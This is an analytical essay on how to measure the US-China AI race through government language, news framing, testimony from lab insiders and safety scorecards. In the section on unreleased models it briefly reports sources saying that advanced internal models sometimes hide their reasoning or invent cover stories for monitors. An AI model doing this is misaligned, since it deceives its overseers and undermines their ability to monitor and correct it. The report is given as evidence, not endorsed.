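Government spending on AI is hard to add up, but most government documents about AI are public and carry a date, and some explicitly describe a race. Analysts can turn these descriptions into an indicator by coding them, which means sorting each passage into categories under written rules so that two people who read the same document should get the same result.

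### The coding procedure

Analysts should choose the documents before looking for race language, or they will tend to pick the most belligerent ones. Schiff, for example, analysed a fixed set of 63 US federal documents on AI policy from 2016 to 2020. Comparing documents of the same kind also helps. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which codes the AI strategies of 13 African countries, warns that national strategies often contain visionary language that goes beyond what governments can carry out soon. Analysts can fairly compare a strategy with an earlier one by the same government, but not with a budget or a treaty.

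The analyst then defines the competition frame. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counts any passage that portrays companies, governments or other groups as competing to develop AI. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all qualify. Coders also need rules for difficult cases, and *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) gives several, developed with CSET. A country "outpacing" others counts, because the word implies a competitor. A company "besieged" by an American campaign does not, because only one side is acting. A "trade war" counts only if it concerns AI.

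CSET also codes whether each use is meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the race frame.

At least two people should code some of the documents independently. The analyst should report a rate, such as uses of race language per 1,000 words, because raw counts rise whenever governments write more about AI. However, rates are unreliable for short documents. If a government uses race language once every 1,000 words on average, a 400-word statement still has a 67% chance of containing none.

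### Two studies of news coverage

The largest counts of race language come from news articles rather than official documents. For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs from 2012 to 2019. The number of articles that framed AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

Most uses of the race frame explained the state of the world, though using it to motivate or criticize became more common. Both of these uses appeared more often in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis, than in Reuters. In the United States, people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense most often used the frame to motivate. Abroad, the French and Russian governments stood out. English-language outlets would miss much of what Chinese officials say, so China's absence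 from that list is weak evidence that its officials rarely use the frame this way.

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources from 2012 to 2020. They found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI and searched them for four frames. For the competition frame, they looked for words such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "battle" within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

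| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

Counting uses of the competition frame suggests a surge in 2020 that the rate does not show. That year had 43% of the frame's uses over nine years because journalists were writing far more about AI, but the rate was 1.3%, slightly below the 1.4% average for the whole period. As in the earlier study, the share peaked in 2015 and then levelled out. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that general news outlets had converged on the competition frame, which seems too strong when more than 95% of AI articles used none of the four frames.

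Much of this language is also marketing. Three press-release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 competition articles, or 30%. An article in which a company boasts of its strategic advantage in AI counts the same as one in which a senator warns about China. Coders in a study of racing should therefore record who is said to be racing whom.

The search probably missed about half of the articles that contained a frame. Imbrie and colleagues read 250 AI articles in which the search had found no frame and judged that six of them (2.4%) contained one. At that rate, the search missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles in which it found no frame, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found. With a sample of 250, the true number missed could be from about 1,100 to 6,300. The trend would still hold if the search missed the same fraction every year. The sources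 also exclude The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post.

### How reliably people and software find the frame

In the project behind Ghosh and Loustaunau's software, human coders agreed on 97% of articles and 87% of paragraphs. When a frame is rare, coders can agree often by chance. About 7% of the articles on AI contained this one, so two people who each marked that share at random would still agree on 87.5% of the articles. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. For articles, kappa is (0.97 − 0.875)/(1 − 0.875), or 0.76, which is good but less impressive than 97%.

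The frame appeared in about 7% of paragraphs too, so 87% agreement across all paragraphs would be no better than chance. The coders can't have been that inconsistent, because software learned to reproduce their paragraph labels fairly well. The 87% probably measures something else. Anyone publishing a new series should report kappa and say exactly what the coders agreed on.

The software, RheFrameDetect, searches an article for AI keywords, classifies whether the article as a whole contains the competition frame, and then picks out the relevant paragraphs and words. The best paragraph classifier found 87% of the paragraphs that contained the frame, and 76% of the paragraphs it flagged actually contained it. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.81.

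The best F1 score for whole articles was only 0.33. One of the two classifiers that reached it found 24% of the articles with the frame, and 54% of the articles it flagged contained the frame. Because this stage comes first, the full system would discard about three-quarters of the relevant articles before looking at their paragraphs. An analyst could skip this stage and run the paragraph classifier on every article, but it would raise more false alarms than in Ghosh and Loustaunau's test, which used articles that contained the frame.

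Some of the human labels are doubtful as well. Coders marked "competition" in a passage about robots losing points in a contest, which has nothing to do with a race to develop AI. The software also does not code purpose, which matters most for official documents. Newer language models could probably do better on both counts, but an analyst would still have to check them against a sample coded by people.

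### Coding a few state texts

The table applies CSET's categories to some prominent texts. It is an illustration, since a handful of famous documents cannot yield a rate.

| Text | Competition frame | Purpose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's report, 2024 | Yes, between states and for AGI | Motivate | The commission only advises Congress |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes, between states and for dominance | Explain and motivate | "Dominance" may mean adoption, not AGI |
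| China's AI+ Initiative, 2025, and Five-Year Plan, 2026 | No open race to AGI | Mostly to promote growth | Other competitive language needs coding in Chinese |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | None in its reported terms | – | One page long |
| Officials' accounts of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | Only to set it aside | – | Reporters added the frame |

The clearest case is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's recommendation, which Rendall and colleagues quote, for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The commission explicitly refers to racing, names AGI as the goal, and calls for government action.

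The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is officially titled "Winning the Race". Its first line, as Transformer quotes it, states that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Grammatically this is an explanation, but the officials who signed the introduction call the plan a "roadmap to victory", which is motivation. Coders need a rule for such cases, and the simplest is to code each sentence separately, then code the document as a whole according to what readers are asked to do.

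The Chinese texts are harder to code. Neither plan sets out to reach AGI first, and Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative's most urgent aims are economic growth and coping with demographic change. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. But a government can leave out AGI and still use competitive language. China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI, which implies being ahead of other countries. The absence of AGI is therefore evidence about China's goal, but it doesn't show whether China sees itself in a contest.

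The accord of September 29, 2026 looks like the opposite of race language. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed a single page that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". Trump called it "morally binding", so it had no legal force. The same week, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). A coder who read only the accord would conclude that American language had softened, but might not after including everything else Trump said about AI that week.

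Also on September 29, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Searches for the old keywords will miss documents that use the new term. "Superintelligence" is also no longer a useful sign that a document is about AI far beyond human ability, since the term now covers even ordinary systems such as a chatbot on a government website. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences from the two governments about a dialogue they had agreed to that month. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue". Counting keywords would make this difference in vocabulary look like a large difference in ambition.

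Accounts of the Shenzhen talks raise a problem of attribution. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes the agreement as coming "even as the two countries compete for AI supremacy", a phrase that appears to be the reporter's own. A search for competitive language would count both passages, although Bessent was denying that competition was involved. Coders should work from transcripts where they can, and record who is speaking.

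### Who started the talk of a race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the race with China began largely as a story told in the United States. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay in The Wire China, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI while China pursues long-term development. He also notes that the Trump administration has kept the zero-sum language despite its doubts about AGI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, likewise associates American policymakers and think tanks with the idea that whoever reaches AGI first wins.

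*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, follows this up by studying technology companies and their allies as brokers of the race narrative. Transformer's article describes much of the evidence. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals to the government for the Action Plan and tied it to every request, including looser copyright rules for training data.

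This is good evidence that companies found the race useful, but not that they invented it. American alarm followed a real Chinese plan in 2017, and the article concedes that some of the people who warned about China probably believed what they said. The CSET studies can't show where the idea of a race came from. Their competition frame peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan, but it covers every contest between companies or countries, so the peak doesn't show when Americans began to worry about China. CSET is also not a neutral observer, since Transformer lists it among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

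Others think the race is real, regardless of who first described it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, expects the AGI race between the United States and China to intensify. One Lowy Institute article argues that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. Official documents are a poor test of this argument about incentives, because a government that reasoned this way would have little wish to say so publicly. Another Lowy Institute article takes a middle position, that Chinese developers are "doggedly in pursuit" of American ones but there is no finish line.

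The two sides partly answer different questions. Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better case on how the AGI version of the story spread, but that does not show how China behaves now. Evidence on chips and Chinese companies' plans is more useful for judging China's current behavior.

### From words to racing

Race language is weak evidence of racing because speakers also use it for other purposes. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China while Sam Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed six other Senate hearings on AI, where most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry.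 Leach found that participants used shared stories about AI to portray some kinds of regulation as infeasible or even anti-American.

People use the AI race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that democracies stay ahead, while Nvidia has called such controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology. Coders should therefore record what each speaker is asking for, and compare what the speaker tells audiences that can grant the request with what they tell audiences that cannot. A company that stresses competition with China to Congress but never to its investors is probably lobbying.

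Race language may also cause racing. Transformer reports that when the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said its first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but the mechanism is plausible. An analyst could test it by checking whether American race language tends to rise before Chinese effort or only afterwards. If it rises first, it belongs among the causes of race intensity, and also counting it as a measure of intensity would confuse a cause with what it affects.

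Official language can also change much faster than the competition it describes. In early October 2026, Trump was rejecting cooperation with China on AI safety. Seven weeks later, he and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Yet the new American rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips took effect the day they met, and the largest technology companies were still increasing their spending. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how its promise about military decisions would work. Leaders tend to sound cooperative at summits, so analysts should compare their language at one summit with their language at another.

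The most useful passages are those in which an official accepts a drawback or a danger and gives a rival as the reason. Pete Hegseth's statement that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" meets this test, as does Trump's refusal to sign an order for a 90-day review because it might weaken America's advantage. The Action Plan's title fails the test because it mentions no drawback or danger. An analyst who can add only one code should use it for such passages, then check whether the testing periods, budgets or safeguards they mention changed.

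## Weighing letters and testimony from inside AI companies

Staff at an AI company can know things that release dates, budgets and official documents don't record, such as why executives chose a launch date, which test a team dropped to meet it, and what managers said about rivals. For example, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reports that half a dozen current and former employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, described poor morale that was contributing to delays. Without their accounts, outsiders could have read Google's 175 days without a frontier release as caution.

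Reorganisations are just as hard to interpret from outside. OpenAI dismantled its mission alignment team in February 2026, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). This could mean that safety had become a lower priority or that the same people were doing the work elsewhere.

### How to grade a claim

Insiders can be mistaken or resentful, and they may be paid in shares. Analysts should grade each claim rather than each person, since the same person can be a better witness to some events than to others.

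Direct knowledge counts for more than hearsay. An engineer whose manager said to skip a test is a better source on it than a colleague who heard about it later. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) relays workers' concerns as described by someone who co-wrote a government-commissioned report, so readers get those concerns third-hand.

Specific claims are also better evidence than general ones because other people can check them. An evaluator can't check a complaint that safety is an afterthought, but if a researcher says that the team dropped its biology tests on a particular model in March, the evaluator can look at the records.

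A claim is more credible if the speaker loses money or a job by making it, or if it weakens their own argument. Claims that raise the value of the speaker's shares or excuse the speaker's own decisions need support from other sources.

The analyst then has to estimate how many independent accounts there are. People who attend the same meetings and read the same internal messages tend to say similar things. If the correlation between any two accounts is *ρ*, then *n* accounts are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 24 accounts are worth about three. The real correlation is usually unknown, but it is 1 for articles that all repeat one report, like those on OpenAI's shortened testing.

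Finally, testimony bears on race intensity only if it connects a company's decision to a rival. Many insiders say that AI is dangerous or is advancing too fast, but both could be true even if their company had no competitors.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The largest body of insider testimony is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 people from frontier AI companies. It warns that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and says each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories ask the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US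 for a way to pace AI*.

The number of signatories kept changing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from July 28, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison gives a later count of 1,324.

Analysts need headcounts to convert signatures into a share of staff, and the available headcounts are poor. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz relays figures that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn on July 28. Tetley (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by year-end. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October letter by three former employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a later count of 394 OpenAI signatories.

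| Company | Signatories | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.3% |
| OpenAI, later count | 394 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.8% |
| OpenAI, later count | 394 | 8,000 (planned for December) | 4.9% |
| OpenAI, later count | 394 | 4,500 (March) | 8.8% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only, LinkedIn) | 1.9% |

OpenAI's share could be less than half of Anthropic's or nearly equal to it, depending on which headcount is used. LinkedIn's July figure for OpenAI is well above the company's target for December, so it may include contractors and people who have left. The March figure is too low for July because OpenAI was hiring quickly. Google's 1.9% divides signatories from all of Google, including its cloud business, by DeepMind's staff alone, so it is not a real share.

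Even an accurate share would be hard to interpret. Employees who did not sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the statement, so the share only sets a minimum for how many agree. Signing was also fairly safe at Anthropic and OpenAI, because both companies endorsed the statement and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is therefore not independent of the companies, and differences between their shares may reflect how strongly managers supported it. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceXAI's staff were conspicuously missing from the signatories.

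The signatories also disagree with one another, as The Decoder notes. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks the world is in a "deadly race" and must slow down to survive. The wording was broad enough for both to sign, and Mowshowitz thinks parts of it are deliberately ambiguous.

All the signatories did accept the sentence about competitive pressure. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who are in a position to know. Their signatures are good evidence that many insiders believe their companies cannot easily slow down alone. But the sentence is general and gives no example of a decision that the pressure changed. People who want government to coordinate a slowdown also have a reason to say that companies cannot slow down by themselves.

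An earlier letter was more specific about how rivalry works. In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees supported Anthropic's refusal to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter describes companies reacting to what they expect a rival to do, though it concerns limits on use, not speed. Few of the signatories probably took part in the negotiations.

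### Resignations since 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to let staff take concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. The increase from 13 signatories to 1,171 in two years is weak evidence about whether racing intensified, because the first group was criticising its employers and the second had its employers' approval.

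Several people left OpenAI that year over safety. Jan Leike, who had led its Superalignment team, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, and expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such agreements. Leike had firsthand knowledge, but he blamed the focus on products rather than competition with a rival.

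Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more useful, partly because he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. That admission is more credible because it weakens his own case, though he would not have seen every decision in his short time there. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he is not entirely free of financial interest.

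Coxon's fear was about the future. He argued that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" among people justifying pushing ahead. This is first-hand evidence of how staff talked about rivals, but it would be stronger if it were tied to a date and a decision.

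Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but thought Anthropic was trying its best (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Samuel Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). Only Marks's remark is about racing. Both men were responding to Coxon, so the three accounts are not independent, and Axios called the warnings impossible to validate.

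### The OpenAI dismissals and what silence means

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to the evaluator METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

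Korbak had been METR's technical contact during that investigation. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. They deny leaking to the press and say they believe they acted within the scope of their jobs.

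The three know firsthand what they did and what OpenAI told them, but they have an obvious interest in clearing their names, as OpenAI does in defending its decision. Without the specifics, outsiders cannot settle who is right. Neither side blames a rival, so the dismissals are not themselves evidence of racing.

One part of the letter does concern rivals. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning people can still follow their reasoning. The letter quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as wanting to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures". Companies would need such commitments if each expected the others to adopt a more capable but less readable design and felt it would then have to do the same.

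The dismissals matter more for interpreting silence. Korbak and colleagues say that people they used to work with are now afraid to speak. Suppose that 20 people know a company cut a safety test to beat a rival, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a journalist. The chance that nobody talks is 36%. If fear lowers each person's chance to 1%, the chance that nobody talks rises to 82%. An analyst who initially saw a 50% chance that the company had cut the test should lower that estimate to 26% after hearing nothing in the first case, but only to 45% in the second. Confidentiality agreements have the same effect. A fall in leaks after October 2026 would therefore be poor evidence that OpenAI was racing less.

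### Fears about unreleased models

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal and questioning whether to train new ones at all. Researchers and employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

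An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

Mills's report is strong evidence of alarm but only weak evidence that companies are racing. More than two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but the count doesn't show what share of staff agree. Some of the people describing the debates worked outside the companies, and Mills does not say how many. Most of what the sources said is about danger. Their most specific claim, which an evaluator with access could check, is that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a cover story for monitors. The fear about profits is a prediction, and a company can put profits first without worrying about rivals.

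### Amodei as an interested witness

Dario Amodei published two essays on slowing down, in September and November 2026. As Anthropic's chief executive, he knows what the company decided and why. He also has a lot to gain if people judge those decisions favorably.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits if everyone slows down together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, himself says that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. The September proposal therefore cannot show a willingness to give up that advantage, though this doesn't make his concern insincere.

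The claims in that essay deserve different weight. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed, a claim that flatters the company and is hard to check. In a January essay, excerpted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he similarly wrote that preparing detailed safety reports took effort Anthropic could have spent on commercial advantage, but he gave no figure for the effort. He also admits that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, had happened at Anthropic. That admission is better evidence, though about safety rather than rivals, because it was embarrassing and the company published an account of the incidents.

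Anthropic's share prospectus reveals more on that point. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build its own successors, and that it will not limit its pace alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators. Companies can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, although their lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk. Ordinary shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to hurry, because its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The pressure described in the prospectus must therefore come mainly from competitors, customers and the need for capital.

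About a month after filing the prospectus, Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run without waiting for anyone else. It acted with more restraint than its prospectus had implied, and analysts should give its actions more weight than the prospectus or the essays.

### A better instrument

Letters and leaks come from people who choose to speak, so nobody knows how typical their views are. A repeated anonymous survey of staff would fix much of this problem. An outside body would take a full staff list from each company, draw a sample from every department and ask the same questions each quarter. Amodei and Altman have promised access similar to that of employees to outside evaluators, who could run the survey.

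Survey questions should be about events, because "Are you worried about racing?" would mostly measure mood. It would be better to ask whether the respondent's team had shortened or dropped a planned safety test in the past three months, and whether a manager had given a competitor's release as a reason. If more people said yes in quarters when a rival took the lead, and fewer when the rival fell behind, the survey would come close to measuring a reaction to competition.

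Knowing how many people were asked also lets us calculate how much non-response matters. If 60% of the sample answers and 20% of those say yes, the true share in the sample is between 12% and 52%, whereas we can't calculate an upper limit from the petition.

People who fear dismissal may not trust a promise of anonymity. A survey can protect them by having each respondent toss a coin in private, answer yes on heads whatever the truth, and answer honestly on tails, so that no individual yes reveals the truth for certain. If 58% say yes, the analyst subtracts the 50% produced by the coin and doubles the remainder to get an estimate of 16%. This method is less precise than a direct question. With 400 respondents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points instead of four. The surveyor should also withhold results for small teams, where colleagues could guess who had answered.

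Whistleblower law only partly protects people who give this kind of testimony. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the law itself, to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections don't cover a researcher who tells a newspaper or a surveyor that managers moved a launch to beat a rival. Companies would therefore have to waive their confidentiality terms for the survey in writing, and any refusal would be worth recording.

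## Using outside scorecards of safety practices

Several outside bodies already grade AI developers on the safety practices they publish, which doesn't require the companies' permission as a staff survey would. These scorecards measure the level of a developer's disclosed safety practice, while race intensity predicts how that practice changes under pressure from rivals. A developer that has never tested much could therefore get the same low grade as one that cut its tests last month to beat a rival.

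### How the scorecards are made

The broadest scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the grades to a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A), averaged them within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). No company scored above a C+, and SpaceXAI (graded under its old name, xAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

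SaferAI, another non-profit, grades only the companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, and two others checked the scores. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from the 12 frameworks for each criterion would score 51%.

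AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, also fixes its weights in advance. Risk assessment counts for 27% of the total score and preventing models from scheming against their developers for 21%. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) scored Anthropic at 27%, Google DeepMind at 21% and OpenAI at 17%.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores disclosure item by item. In Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, one item gives a point if the company names its web crawler and explains how websites can opt out. Anthropic scored zero on another item, about the use of customers' data in training. Such narrow items require little judgment from graders, which makes them easy to repeat each year, but they measure openness rather than safety.

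Other trackers follow the promises that 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies said they would not develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025) found that most had failed to keep every part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published a framework, and Stelling and colleagues name six signatories that have not, including Mistral and Zhipu. A tracker that records only whether a framework exists will miss a company that later weakens its framework.

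### Scoring the same questions twice

To look for signs of racing in a safety scorecard, an analyst should track each developer's marks on the items that every edition scores the same way, and check whether those marks drop after a rival's release.

The last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* nearly allow a like-for-like comparison. The December 2025 edition had 35 indicators. The July 2026 edition kept them all and added two, on military use and on the handling of serious incidents. Both new indicators are in the Current Harms domain, so the indicators in the other five domains are unchanged.

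The institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, but an analyst can work backwards from the overall score. Anthropic's 2.67 in December is the average of six domain scores, so they add up to 16.02. Its C+ in Current Harms means a score between 2.3 and 2.7. Subtracting the midpoint, 2.5, leaves 13.52 for the other five domains, an average of 2.70. The same calculation for July gives 2.62, a fall of 0.08.

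| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall change | Change in the five unchanged domains | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | −0.08 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | −0.10 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | −0.08 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | +0.39 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | −0.43 | Both times |
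| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | −0.20 | Neither time |
| SpaceXAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.62 | December only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | −0.53 | Neither time |

Because each letter covers a range, the figures for the unchanged domains could be wrong by about 0.08, or 0.15 for SpaceXAI.

Every developer's score fell except Meta's. The average drop was 0.16 overall and 0.21 in the unchanged domains, so the new questions did not cause the drop and may have made it look smaller.

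Changes in the panel could explain the small falls at the top. Six experts graded both editions, two left and one joined. If the six kept their marks the same and everyone graded every domain, a newcomer who marked about 0.6 points below the average would account for the drops at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. SpaceXAI fell by 0.6 points, and even a newcomer who gave it an F in every domain would account for only about 0.2 of that, unless the two who left had been unusually generous. Each expert actually graded only some domains, so one person could have had a larger effect, but outsiders cannot check this because the institute keeps individual marks confidential.

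The six may also have become stricter. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who sat on both panels, said in July that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". A grader who thinks more capable models need more protection will give the same practices a lower mark as models improve.

Going back further makes the trend less clear. For the seven companies in all three editions since July 2025, the average score went from 1.40 to 1.64 and then to 1.47. But the institute changed more of the questions between the first two editions than between the last two. Even the original number of questions is unclear, because the web page for the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives 33 indicators, while the institute's two-page summary gives 34. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 between July and December 2025, then lost most of that gain. In the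 same months the institute added two graders and began briefing the panel on Chinese regulation, so DeepSeek itself may have changed much less than its score did.

Some scorecard items can be checked without a panel's judgment. One is whether a company has run a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people cause harm. As of July 2025, Anthropic was the only company that had run one on biological risks. It ran none in the cycle graded in December 2025, and by July 2026 no company had run one on the flagship models in the index. This is a real decline in a disclosed practice, but nothing in the scorecards links it to competition from a rival.

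### Pause pledges and rivals' releases

A domain grade can rise while the practice most relevant to racing gets weaker. In its original framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Stelling and colleagues note that the rewritten version, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* dates to February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B−. Meta's rose from D+ to C−, although it too had backed away from pausing. Both companies' documents had presumably improved elsewhere. The pause pledge matters more than the rest of the framework for measuring race intensity, so analysts should record it separately.

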